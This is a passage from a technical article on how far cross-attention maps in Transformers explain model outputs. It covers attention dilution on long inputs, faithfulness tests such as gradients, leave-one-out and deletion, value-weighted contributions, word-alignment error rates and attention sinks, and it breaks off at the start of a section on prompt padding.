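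Veličković and colleagues also trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in a set and report its class. They trained it on sets of up to 16 items, where its accuracy was 98.6%. Accuracy fell to 53.8% on 1,024 items and 12.4% on 16,384. Lowering the temperature whenever the weights were too spread out raised these last two scores only slightly, to 57.7% and 14.0%.

If thinning were the only problem, a hard lookup with the same scores should solve it. Mohsenvand tested this on two tasks and got different results. In one, based on the card game SET, a network trained with 8 cards on the table had to recognise whether any two of them completed a set with a card in hand. With 364 cards on the table, its accuracy was 72.0%. Multiplying the scores by 2, 4 and 8 raised this to 83.1%, 98.7% and 99.7%, and a hard lookup reached 99.8%, so thinning explains nearly all of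 that failure. In the other task, a replication of the search for the largest item, a hard lookup was right on only 36.3% of sets of 4,096 items. The learned scores contained errors of a few thousandths of the range, which were too small to matter among 16 items but large enough to change the order of the top items among thousands.

The proposed remedies mostly make attention sharper as inputs grow. *TabICLv2* (2026), a paper on a model for data tables, describes Scalable Softmax, which multiplies every score by s·log n, where each head learns its own s. A position whose score leads by Δ then gets n^(sΔ) times the weight of a competitor. There are about n competitors, so attention stays focused on that position if sΔ is greater than 1. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that can give low-scoring positions a weight of exactly zero, which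 keeps the weight on a fixed number of relevant positions from shrinking. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) reports that sharpening attention without retraining substantially reduced the loss of retrieval accuracy on texts longer than those in training.

Most of these failures occur on inputs much larger than the training examples. A detector that always gets about 950 cells, or a speech recogniser that never gets more than 375 vectors, can learn score gaps large enough for inputs of that size, so thinning is less likely to make it fail.

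### Why it is not document search

"Retrieval" more often refers to finding documents in a large collection. A modern search engine of this kind computes and stores a vector for each passage in advance. When it receives a question, it computes a vector for the question and returns the passages whose vectors have the largest dot products with it. This is a hard lookup because the engine returns several passages and excludes the rest, and a person can read exactly what it found.

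Cross-attention works only on an input that something else has already selected, and it returns a blend of vectors. If the encoder reads the question together with each passage, searching a large collection also takes too much computation, because the system has to encode every passage again for every question. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020), which describes a widely used search engine based on stored vectors, rules out "cross-attention" for this reason. However, it uses the term loosely for any model that reads the question and passage together.

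In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested how well attention can replace a search engine. They put whole document collections into the input of a small decoder-only model and trained it to write the ID of the document that best answers a question. With 500 documents, the model was right 95.8% of the time, about the same as a stored-vector search engine built from the same network (95.5%). With 10,000 documents, the search engine's accuracy fell to 20.2% and the model's to 0.2%.

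They traced the collapse to thinning. In the layer where the model commits to the first digit of its answer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, but the output shrank by only about a third. Later layers therefore received a substantial vector made almost entirely from the wrong documents. Scaling the scores by the logarithm of the number of documents closed most of the gap to the search engine. Keeping only the 256 best documents from a middle layer onward did too, bringing accuracy to 18.8%. Adding a learned term to the softmax total, as in GPT-OSS, achieved only 2.5%. Such a term lets a head return less when nothing matches, but it doesn't make the right document stand out from the others.

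### Attention scores as a teacher for search engines

Many question-answering systems combine the two kinds of retrieval. A search engine fetches passages, and a model called the reader uses them to write the answer. *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) uses a reader called Fusion-in-Decoder. Its encoder pairs each of 100 passages with the question and processes each pair separately. The system then joins the outputs into one list of up to 25,000 positions, and the decoder cross-attends over the whole list.

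Izacard and Grave used cross-attention to estimate which passages were useful without paying people to label them. They scored each passage by averaging its tokens' cross-attention scores, before softmax, over all layers and heads at the first token of the answer. The reader got 48.2% of answers exactly right with all 100 passages, 42.9% with the search engine's top ten, and 46.8% with the ten that had the highest attention scores.

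This is better evidence than a picture of the weights, because Izacard and Grave removed passages and measured the effect on the answers. Their results show that when scores are averaged over every head and layer, whole passages with higher scores tend to be more useful. But the highest-scoring passage may not have produced a particular answer, especially since several of the ten may contain the same fact.

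They then trained the search engine to reproduce the reader's scores, used it to fetch new passages, trained a new reader on those and repeated the cycle. When they started with BM25, a standard method that matches words, the share of questions with the answer in the top 20 passages rose from 59.3% to 80.4% in two rounds on a question set called NaturalQuestions. When they started with a language model that had no training in search, it rose from 4.8% to 67.8% in three. When they started with a good search engine, the method raised the share of correct final answers from 48.2% to 50.1% on NaturalQuestions and from 65.0% to 69.3% on TriviaQA. *Scaling Down, LiTting Up* (2023) later used such scores directly to reorder passages, without training a search engine on them.

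The usefulness of the scores depends on the reader that produces them. *Unveiling the Magic* (Li, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) used a decoder-only reader, so it took the self-attention weights as the signal. Initially, the search engine's top five results included a passage with the answer for 39% of the questions in NaturalQuestions. Training the search engine on attention from a reader that had not been trained for the task cut this to 3%, while training the reader first raised it to 64.5%.

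Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Atlas*, compared attention with more direct signals for training a search engine. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector, which worked slightly better than using the raw scores. One alternative signal measured how probable the correct answer became when the reader had a given document. With 64 training examples, the average score over three tasks was 43.0 with the attention signal, 45.7 with the probability signal and 42.2 with the search engine left unchanged. With 1,024 examples, the scores were 51.4, 51.0 and 51.1. Izacard and colleagues saw no systematic difference between the signals and chose the probability signal for the final system because it was more stable. The result that made Atlas well known, answering 42.4% of NaturalQuestions correctly after 64 examples and beating a model about fifty times its size,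 is therefore not evidence that attention scores measure relevance.

### Merged attention

In a standard decoder layer, the weights over the source and the weights over the prefix each add up to 1. Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025), in *T5Gemma 2*, combined the two steps in a family of encoder-decoder models from Google DeepMind. Their "merged attention" puts the encoder's and decoder's vectors into one list, computes keys and values for all of them with the same matrices, and applies a single softmax. In a test on an earlier model, this removed 6.5% of the parameters and lowered the average score from 47.8 to 47.5, a drop Zhang and colleagues considered acceptable. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that in the finished models each picture also goes through the encoder, as 256 vectors, so more weight on the image leaves less for the prefix.

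A map over the source has to be read differently in such a model. Suppose the source scores are again 2, 1 and 3, and the prefix has two positions with scores of 3 and 2. The source then gets 52% of the weight, and E gets 0.35 instead of 0.665. If the prefix scores are 6 and 5, the source gets only 5%. The proportions among A, B and E are the same in both cases, so a source map scaled to its own maximum looks identical whether the source gets half the head's weight or almost none. Anyone drawing such a map should therefore print the source's total share next to it. This share measures how the head's weight is divided between source and prefix, which separate softmaxes can't measure, but it takes an experiment to find out how far the output depends on each.

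## What it would take for a map to explain a decision

An attention map can be bright over an object even when the model relied on something else to detect it. Suppose a detector reports a dog in a photograph, and its map is bright over the dog. If nearly every dog in the training photographs was on a leash, the model may have relied on the leash, and might report a dog wherever a leash lies on the grass. The map can still be bright over the dog, for instance because self-attention in the encoder has carried information about the leash into the vectors for the dog's cells.

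### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. The map highlighting the dog is plausible but unfaithful. Most viewers would take a map highlighting the leash for a mistake, even though it would be faithful.

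The difference matters most when someone acts on the explanation. A lender in the United States that refuses credit must state its main reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that an unfaithful explanation could give a harmless reason for a refusal that was based on a protected characteristic.

Readers can't tell whether a map is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For the same reason, they reject comparisons with human answers as a test of faithfulness. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), a paper on heat maps for image classifiers, applies this to boxes people draw around objects, since a faithful map will score badly against the box if the classifier uses the object's surroundings.

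*A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025) compares the cross-attention weights between two recurrent encoders with human annotations. The model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and annotators had highlighted the words that justify the answer. The weights matched the highlights only loosely, and many fell on unimportant words. But the dataset has a known bias in that words about animals and the outdoors are especially common in pairs where the second sentence does follow. A model could exploit this bias, and a faithful map would then look odd to anyone unaware of it. The loose match is therefore evidence against the plausibility of the weights, but it doesn't show whether they are faithful.

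### Whether maps help people

A map can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the maps that highlight content words, and they would make better decisions, even though the maps show nothing about how the model works.

In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested how useful explanations are to people. They randomly assigned 180 people with no background in the field to nine groups and showed them a network's guesses at the species of birds in photographs. Five groups also saw heat maps, three saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw no explanation. The participants then predicted when the network would be right or wrong, and Akula and Zhu used these predictions to measure justified trust and reliance.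 The heat-map groups did not differ significantly from the group without explanations. People who saw explanations based on concepts such as stripes, or on what would have to change for a different answer, did significantly better. On a usefulness scale of 0 to 9, the heat maps scored between 1.5 and 2.1 and the other explanations between 6.1 and 7.4.

The experiment supports less than the title claims, because the network, VGG-16, is a convolutional classifier with no cross-attention, and the "attention maps" came from methods that use gradients, internal activations or altered images rather than attention weights. The study is evidence that coloured regions on a photograph do little to help laypeople predict a classifier's mistakes. This probably applies to cross-attention maps too, since they look much the same. Experts may get more from such maps. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol,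 Detjen and Petersen, 2026) cites a study in which radiologists considered attention-based maps useful.

### How faithful, and to which decision?

An explanation is simpler than the model, so it leaves something out, and for some inputs the omission will matter. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that no method will be faithful everywhere, and that finding one more counterexample achieves little. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs. A method might be faithful enough when a model classifies the sentiment of film reviews, but not when it answers questions.

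Testing whether a map explains a decision requires specifying the decision first. Xiang and colleagues, whose method draws cross-attention maps for detectors, leave this choice to the user or the test protocol, which can, for example, pick out one box. Even one box may be too broad. In DETR, one object query produces both the class and the box, so its map can't show separately why the model chose "dog" over "wolf" and why it put the left edge where it did. Similarly, a translation decoder computes its attention weights before it selects a word, so the same map accompanies "fermée" and every word the model rejected.

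Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the choice of class matters, using a Transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They removed image patches in the order each map ranked them and recorded the model's average confidence as they did so, so a lower score means a better map. A random order scored 0.512, the last layer's attention weights scored 0.407, and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients for one chosen class, scored 0.336. Averaging the Grad-CAM maps over all three classes raised the score to 0.475, worse than plain attention. Most of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from being computed for a single class. The classifier was right on only 57% of test scans, and the maps might rank differently with a more accurate one.

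An explanation also has to make a specific claim. "The model used the leash" can mean that the output depends on the leash or that the leash is enough to produce it. Suppose the score for "dog" is 0.9 on the whole photograph, 0.3 without the leash, 0.6 without the dog's head, 0.4 with the leash alone and 0.7 with the head alone. A map that highlights the leash is better if the claim is about dependence, because removing the leash lowers the score more, but a map that highlights the head is better if the claim is about sufficiency, because the head alone scores higher. Shanklin and colleagues prove that common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders in this way. They think neither measure is wrong, and that the right choice depends on what people will use the explanation for.

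### The argument under test

Someone who points to a bright region as the reason for an output relies on five premises:

1. The weight measures how much the decoder retrieves from a position.
2. The position stands for the input beneath it.
3. The map on display stands for all heads and layers.
4. What the decoder retrieves decides the output.
5. A different map would have given a different output.

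Therefore the bright regions drove the decision.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. In the worked example, the end marker had two thirds of the weight but supplied almost nothing. The leash example shows that a position can contain information from elsewhere in the input. A figure may show only one of a model's 48 sets of weights. The feminine ending of "fermée" may come from the French words already written, regardless of what the decoder retrieves from the English. If the model would have produced the same output with very different weights, these particular weights can't have determined it.

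The premises are also matters of degree, so moderate doubts add up. If each premise held for 80% of maps, independently of the others, all five would hold for only 33%. In practice they are unlikely to be independent, and a model whose maps often meet one premise may also do well on several others.

### Gradients

To test whether a map explains a decision, researchers change something and see how the output changes. A gradient is the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change in one input. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all inputs, and plotting them over the input produces a saliency map.

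The effect of slightly changing part of an input can be a poor guide to the effect of removing it. Suppose a detector converts evidence into a probability with the usual S-shaped curve, and the dog's muzzle supplies 10 units of evidence while the rest of the picture supplies none. The probability of "dog" is 0.99995. The curve's slope there is only about 0.00005, so the saliency map is dark over the muzzle, even though removing the muzzle would lower the probability to 0.5. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this gradient saturation and describes integrated gradients as a remedy. This method adds up the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and in this example it recovers the full difference of 0.5. But most inputs along the path are faded versions of the original, and the model may never have seen such images in training.

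### Leave-one-out

A more direct test removes one part of the input, runs the model again and records the change in the output. Each part needs a separate run, so DETR's 950 cells require 950 extra runs. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this test as its standard of comparison and illustrates it with a model that multiplies its three inputs. With inputs 2, 3 and 4, the output is 24. Setting any one of them to zero makes the output zero, so each gets a score of 24, and the scores add up to three times the output.

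Redundant inputs cause the opposite problem. If a leash and a collar are each enough for the model to report a dog, removing either one alone changes nothing, so the test scores both at zero even though they are the only two things the model used.

Removing a position also changes the other attention weights, because they must still add up to 1. In the worked example, removing the end marker E raises A's weight from 0.245 to 0.731 and B's from 0.090 to 0.269. The head's result jumps from (1.05, 0.43) to (2.92, 1.08), although E had contributed only (0.07, 0.07). If the weights kept their old values, the result would barely change. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) therefore distinguishes tests that recompute attention after a change from tests that hold it fixed. Holding it fixed isolates the content that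 a position supplied, while recomputing it also includes the position's effect on the other weights, which may be larger.

Methods meant to measure the same importance often disagree. A study by You and colleagues compared several with leave-one-out on BERT, an encoder-only Transformer that they had trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews. Integrated gradients had a correlation of −0.05 on short reviews and 0.00 on long ones. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, had correlations of 0.08 and 0.04. Two versions of relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the inputs layer by layer, had higher correlations on short reviews, at 0.22 and 0.52. But AttnLRP, the version with 0.22, can score the inputs of the same function differently depending on the order of computation. For the product of 2, 3 and 4, it scores the inputs 6, 6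 and 12 if the network multiplies the first two numbers first, and 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies the last two first.

Low agreement with such a method is therefore weak evidence against an attention map. It could mean that the map is wrong, that the method is wrong, or that the two measure different things.

### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test removes the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest, a few at a time, and tracks how fast the model's confidence falls. The insertion test starts from an empty input and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so confidence should rise quickly if the explanation is good. Both tests remove or restore many parts together, so they can catch redundancy that leave-one-out misses.

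Pixels deleted from an image have to be replaced with something. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 15 explanation methods by deletion on over 2,000 photographs, using a convolutional classifier. The ranking changed markedly depending on whether the replacement was, for example, black, noise or the average colour. They proved that this can happen even with a linear model. Suppose the output is 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 5. Replacing a with zero lowers the output by 3 and replacing b with zero lowers it by 5, so b matters more. Adding 0.5 to a instead raises the output by 1.5, while adding 0.5 to b raises it by 0.5, so a matters more. Both rankings are correct, but they measure the effects of different changes.

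The filling can also produce inputs unlike anything in training, and the model's response may then reflect the strangeness of the input more than the loss of information. In the MRI study, Poolpol and colleagues found that replacing patches with black left every method between 0.346 and 0.358, with a random order at 0.355. On this evidence none of the maps was any good. When they excluded the patches from the attention computation instead, a random order scored 0.512 and the maps between 0.336 and 0.447. (An encoder-decoder model needs the exclusion in the encoder too. By the time cross-attention reads the encoder's output, other positions may already contain information from the missing patch.)

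Strange inputs are a bigger problem for insertion than for deletion, since insertion starts from an image that is all filling. Picard and colleagues found that 80% of insertion's score came from images far from the training data. Its rankings were more stable than deletion's, but they attributed this to insertion giving better scores to whichever method makes the image look normal fastest. The fillings that removed information best also produced the strangest images.

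Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, exploited this weakness by adjusting maps directly to raise the insertion score. The resulting maps scored higher than those of any other method they tried. For each original photograph, they then switched off the internal channels that had supported its classification, one after another, until the model's confidence fell by half. With those channels still off, the optimised maps kept about 80% of their insertion score. The pixels were producing the right class by a route the model had not used on the intact photograph. On a vision Transformer, even completely black images could trigger the class. A good insertion score therefore shows that the highlighted pixels can produce the output, but not that they did so in the original image.

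*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) likewise optimises explanations for the insertion and deletion curves. It checks the explanations with two kinds of filling because the scores are sensitive to such settings. Once a method has been fitted to a test, a high score on that test is no longer independent evidence of its faithfulness.

A flawed test can also misrank explanation methods for text. Huang and Chan examined a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score, then measures how well the model's output is preserved. On film reviews, with the language model Llama, random importance scores achieved a result of 0.132, ahead of integrated gradients at 0.089 and raw attention at 0.052. The random scores were higher on average, so the test kept about 80 words for them and only 17 or 18 for the other two methods. When Huang and Chan adjusted the scores so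 that every method kept the same number of words, random scores came last, and raw attention came first or second for both models they tested. The flaw had nearly reversed the ranking. Both models are decoder-only, so the attention weights were self-attention weights, but the same flaw could affect tests of cross-attention.

The tests also give conflicting results. In the BERT study, AttnLRP beat the other version of relevance propagation on deletion for short reviews (0.83 against 0.79, where higher is better), although it agreed much less with leave-one-out. On long reviews, leave-one-out scored 3.14 on deletion, while the best method scored 6.75. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) compared AttnLRP with attention rollout on photographs of Mexican buildings. AttnLRP was slightly better on deletion (0.315 against 0.345, where lower is better) but far worse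 on insertion (0.552 against 0.848, where higher is better). Rollout also matched more closely where people had looked while identifying the architectural style, but this measures plausibility.

No one has correct importance scores to settle such conflicts. *XAI-Units* (2025) notes that the usual measures therefore give only a rough ranking of methods. A finding deserves more trust if it holds under several fillings and several tests, and if a random map does clearly worse.

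### Altered weights

Another test changes the attention weights but not the input. A researcher can make the weights equal, shuffle them or move high weights to another position, and then let the decoder continue with the new weighted sum. This examines the attention map more directly than the other tests do, and it doesn't require giving the model photographs with parts blacked out.

But a shuffled blend can be as far from the later layers' usual input as a blackened photograph is from the encoder's, so the output may change only because the decoder received a vector it can't use. An unchanged output is also ambiguous, because another head may have supplied the same information, or the values may be so similar that the weights hardly matter. If A and B both had the value (4, 0), moving weight from one to the other would not change the result. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention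 Head Intervention* (2026) describes experiments from 2019 in which very different weights gave the same prediction, which started a dispute over what such results prove.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026), researchers fed importance scores from explanation methods into the attention of translation models. Some of these scores were highly effective in the encoder's self-attention. In cross-attention they rarely helped, and replacing the weights outright with the scores often caused large drops in translation quality. Translation therefore depends on suitable cross-attention weights, but this doesn't show that the original weights explain why the model chose a particular word. Bad replacements would do damage even if many other sets of weights worked as well as the originals.

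### Highlighted parts that count against the answer

Even a region that strongly affects the output may have pushed the model away from the decision it made. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, give the example of a review that mentions both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model classifies the review as negative, so "good service" counts against that classification. Attention weights are never negative, so a map can highlight both phrases without showing that they have opposite effects.

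To find out how often this happens, Liu and colleagues removed the part of each input with the largest score and checked whether the model became more or less confident in its answer. If confidence rose after they removed the part with the largest attention weight, that part had counted against the answer. They removed each part in three ways, by cutting it out, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a blank, and averaged the results. They also multiplied the attention weight by its gradient, which can be positive or negative, and tested the gradient's size and sign separately. Where scores could be negative, they picked the part with the largest score regardless of sign. A negative score means the part counts against the answer, so the score is wrong if confidence falls when that part is removed. The table gives the share of cases in which the score had the wrong sign.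 In the first two rows, where no score is negative, these are the cases in which the part counted against the answer.

| Score | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The text models were recurrent and convolutional networks with attention added, so those results may not carry over to Transformers. The image results are more relevant here because one model, LXMERT, uses cross-attention between words and image regions. Its raw attention weights failed in about 40% of cases. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector didn't solve the problem, because the product, like the weight itself, is never negative.

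The test counts only the direction of the change, so a part that raises confidence slightly when removed counts as much as one that raises it a lot. If the brightest part made no real difference, the direction would be close to random. That probably explains some of the failures, because using the size of the gradient, which doesn't indicate direction, still reduced them substantially. The map would have misled anyone who took the brightest part as the reason for the answer, whether that part opposed the answer or hardly affected it.

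## Does the weight measure how much is retrieved?

In the worked example, the weights give a misleading picture of how much the head retrieves from each position. The end marker E has 67% of the weight, but its contribution (the weight times the value) is a vector only 0.09 long. A's contribution is 0.98 long and B's is 0.36. Dividing each length by the total, 1.43, gives these shares:

| Position | Share of the weight | Share of the contribution lengths |
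|---|---|---|
| A | 24% | 68% |
| B | 9% | 25% |
| E | 67% | 7% |

These numbers are invented, but many trained models also give large weights to positions with very short value vectors, so the first premise fails in practice.

### Measuring the contribution

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed replacing the weight with the length of the contribution. They measure it after the head's strip of the output matrix has transformed the value:

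contribution length = ‖weight × f(x)‖, with f(x) = (x × value matrix + bias) × output strip

Here x is the encoder's vector for the position, the double bars stand for the length of a vector, and the bias is a constant vector that some models add to every value.

Kobayashi and colleagues tried this on BERT, whose input contains a separator token at the end of each paragraph. Many of BERT's heads put very large weights on the separator, and earlier researchers had been puzzled that changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. The separator's transformed value tended to be shorter where its weight was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. The separator therefore contributed little despite its weight.

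Among ordinary words, the weight is a better guide. In an average BERT head, the standard deviation of the lengths of the transformed values was about 22% of their mean, so a word with three times the weight of another will usually contribute more. That may be why including value lengths helped Atlas only slightly. But rarer words had longer transformed values (rank correlation 0.75), while the weights hardly depended on how common a word was. So if "the" and "giraffe" have equal weights, "giraffe" probably contributes more.

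### Where lengths mislead

Contributions can cancel. Suppose three positions have weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and values of (5, 0), (−5, 0) and (0, 1). Their contributions are (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 0.2). The first two make up 95% of the contributions' combined length, but they cancel, so the result is (0, 0.2), the third position's contribution.

Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, deal with this by measuring how far each contribution points in the direction of the result:

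contribution weight = weight × (length of value / length of result) × cosine of the angle between them

These numbers add up to 1, and a position whose contribution opposes the result gets a negative number. In the cancelling example, the third position gets 1 and the other two get 0. In the original worked example, A gets 0.80, B gets 0.12 and E gets 0.08.

Cunningham and Cirone tested their measure on four decoder-only language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They set the values of the highest-ranked tokens to zero and recorded how much worse the model predicted text, then did the same with the lowest-ranked tokens. If a measure is good, predictions should get much worse in the first case and only slightly worse in the second. Their measure did best on both tests for all four models, raw attention weights did worst, and weights multiplied by value lengths came in between. They left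 certain special tokens with very large weights in place, so the comparison is mostly about ordinary words. The models use self-attention, but the sum Cunningham and Cirone decompose has the same form in cross-attention.

The projection also has two limitations. It gives zero to both cancelling positions, although setting just one of their values to zero would change the result from (0, 0.2) to (−2, 0.2) or (2, 0.2). And it measures agreement with the result of one attention layer, but later layers may not use every direction in that result. If they used only its second number, A's contribution of (0.98, 0) would have no effect on the output.

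Both measures also leave out E's effect on A and B. As the leave-one-out example showed, E reduces their contributions to about a third of what they would otherwise be. E's large weight is therefore informative, provided the reader knows that its value adds almost nothing to the output.

### Attention against human word alignments

In translation, researchers can compare attention weights with links that people have drawn between words. Finding these links is called word alignment, and the statistical translation systems of the 1990s and 2000s depended on it, as Li (2022) recounts in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*. Human annotators mark some links as sure and others as merely possible. To get links from an attention map, researchers usually pair each word of the translation with the source token that has the largest weight. They score the result with the alignment error rate:

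error rate = 1 − (s + p) / (n + t)

The error rate is 1 − (s + p) / (n + t), where n is the number of links in the map, s is how many of those annotators marked as sure, p is how many they marked as either sure or possible, and t is the annotators' total number of sure links. Suppose annotators marked four sure links between "The door is closed" and "La porte est fermée", and no others. If a map includes three of these links but links "fermée" to the end marker, the error rate is 1 − (3 + 3) / (4 + 4), or 25%.

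Early studies of recurrent translation models gave mixed results. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared attention with the word links produced by fast-align, a standard alignment program. In five of six translation directions, the source word with the largest weight matched fast-align's choice for 72% to 78% of output words. From German to English, the figure was 14.9%. In the printed example, all the links seemed to be off by one position. The translations were still good, and Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation for the mismatch.

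Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, compared attention weights with word alignments made by hand for 508 German–English sentence pairs. Their two recurrent systems had alignment error rates of 60% and 37%, while the statistical aligner GIZA++ had 31%. Closer agreement with the alignments did not always go with better predictions. The system with the lower error rate translated better, but within that system, the weights departed from the alignments almost twice as much for verbs as for nouns, and it still predicted verbs more accurately. A verb's translation can depend on its subject or object, so using information from those words can help the decoder. The alignment error rate therefore measures plausibility, and a high rate doesn't show that the weights misrepresent what the model retrieved.

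### End markers with empty values

In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) studied where the errors come from. They trained a six-layer Transformer with four cross-attention heads per layer to translate German into English, using 1.9 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament. They then compared its averaged weights with the same 508 hand-aligned pairs. In the layer that matched best, 60.6% of the wrong links connected a word to the end-of-sentence marker or the final punctuation mark.

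They then measured the value vectors. In the example they show, the end marker's value had a length of almost zero in every head. They trained the model five times from different random starting points, and a token of this kind developed each time. It was the end marker in four runs and the full stop in the fifth. Training evidently tends to produce a null token, but which token it is depends partly on chance.

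If these tokens hide the useful links, ignoring them should reveal better ones. Ferrando and Costa-jussà set the weights on both tokens to zero and took the largest remaining weight, which cut the error rate from 47.7% to 39.3%. The table compares this with the contribution lengths of Kobayashi and colleagues and with the two alignment programs:

| Method | Error rate, word about to be written | Error rate, word just read |
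|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 47.7% | 29.8% |
| Contribution lengths | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| Weights with end tokens masked | 39.3% | 23.5% |
| fast-align | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| GIZA++ | 21.0% | 21.0% |

The map can be compared with the source of the word the decoder is about to write, as in the first column, or of the word it has just read, as in the second. When the decoder has just read "a" and is about to write "student", the early layers put their weight on "ein", the German for "a", and the later layers on "Schüler", the German for "student". Attention weights are much better at locating the source of the word just read. Li lists a method from 2020 that uses them this way and reaches an error rate of 17.9% when both translation directions are combined, compared with 18.7% for GIZA++. But explaining why the model chose "student" requires the first column, where even the masked weights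 do much worse than both programs.

Kobayashi and colleagues identified the layer with the longest contributions on average. Its links had an error rate of 25.0% when matched to the word just read and 83.0% when matched to the word about to be written. So the layer that retrieved the most mainly retrieved material related to a word already in the prefix. An attention map from that layer, labelled "student", would most likely highlight "ein".

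### Shutting out the source

Ferrando and Costa-jussà interpret the weight on null tokens as a way for the model to skip the source sentence. A head that puts nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero adds almost nothing to the decoder's vector, so the model can rely on the prefix instead. In their example, the decoder has written "ladies and" and is about to write "gentlemen", which an English speaker could guess without seeing the German. Most of the weight goes to the end tokens, and the cross-attention output vector has a small norm.

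They checked this by adding a little random noise to the vectors of either the source words or the prefix and measuring how much the probability of the next word varied. For "gentlemen", noise in the prefix had a large effect. Across the test set, prepositions and similar words most often had more than half their weight on the end tokens (49.1% of cases), while numerals rarely did (6.8%). That makes sense, because "for" is easy to predict after "thanking", but the prefix doesn't show which number the German sentence contains. Nouns, at 24%, fit the pattern less well.

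The paper's full title overstates what the weights alone show when it claims that they "largely explain model predictions". In the map for "gentlemen", the end marker is bright, so a reader might conclude that the end of the sentence prompted the word. Only the value lengths show that the head retrieved almost nothing. The results therefore support reading weights together with values. Because one of the five runs used the full stop, the values have to be measured in the model that produced the map.

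The evidence that empty values exist is stronger than the evidence that they explain predictions. The word-by-word noise results come from one example sentence. The figures for parts of speech cover the whole test set, but they measure where the weight goes, not how much the source still affected the prediction.

### Attention sinks in newer models

An attention sink is a position that attracts very large weights despite carrying little information. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), sinks tend to be the first token or a delimiter in language models, and background patches in vision Transformers. The vision sinks occur in self-attention, but they are a reason for caution with any image attention map that has a bright spot over empty sky.

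Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, found the same pattern as Ferrando and Costa-jussà in a much larger translation model. They ran the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's model for 200 languages, on 1,000 English sentences translated into Swahili, Kikuyu, Somali and Luo. Across all layers and heads, special tokens received 78% to 87% of the cross-attention weight, nearly all of it on the end marker. Content words received 9% to 17%, compared with 17% to 20% for German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi. The figures for the smaller categories are less certain, since the paper puts the language tag at about 2% in one place and at 40–45% in another. Mutisya and Mugane did not measure the values, so their results don't establish that the decoder retrieves little from the end marker.

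They recommend removing special tokens and punctuation from the map and rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1. This is sensible for finding word alignments, but it can mislead someone looking for an explanation. Suppose the end marker has a weight of 0.96 and two words have 0.03 and 0.01. After filtering, the words have 0.75 and 0.25. A step at which the head retrieved almost nothing from the source now looks the same as one at which it retrieved everything from two words. If Ferrando and Costa-jussà are right, the filter removes the most useful information in the map. A better visualization would leave the weights unscaled or show contribution lengths.

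Calling sinks empty may also be an overstatement. In the language models that Cunningham and Cirone studied, the first token's value pointed away from those of the other tokens. They conclude that it counteracts small amounts of information that would accumulate from many irrelevant tokens. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which covers models that handle several kinds of input, likewise reports that sink values are short but structured, and that removing the sink pattern did not improve performance. Something similar could be true of translation models, because Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that the encoder's vectors for the end tokens pointed away from those of the other tokens. However, they did not check whether the transformed values do too, and a value of almost zero length could counteract very little.

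### Padding that carries the prompt

The text encoder in an image generator expects a fixed number of tokens, so the software fills up a short prompt with many padding tokens, which look as if they should be empty. Language models normally exclude padding from attention, but image generators often leave it in.

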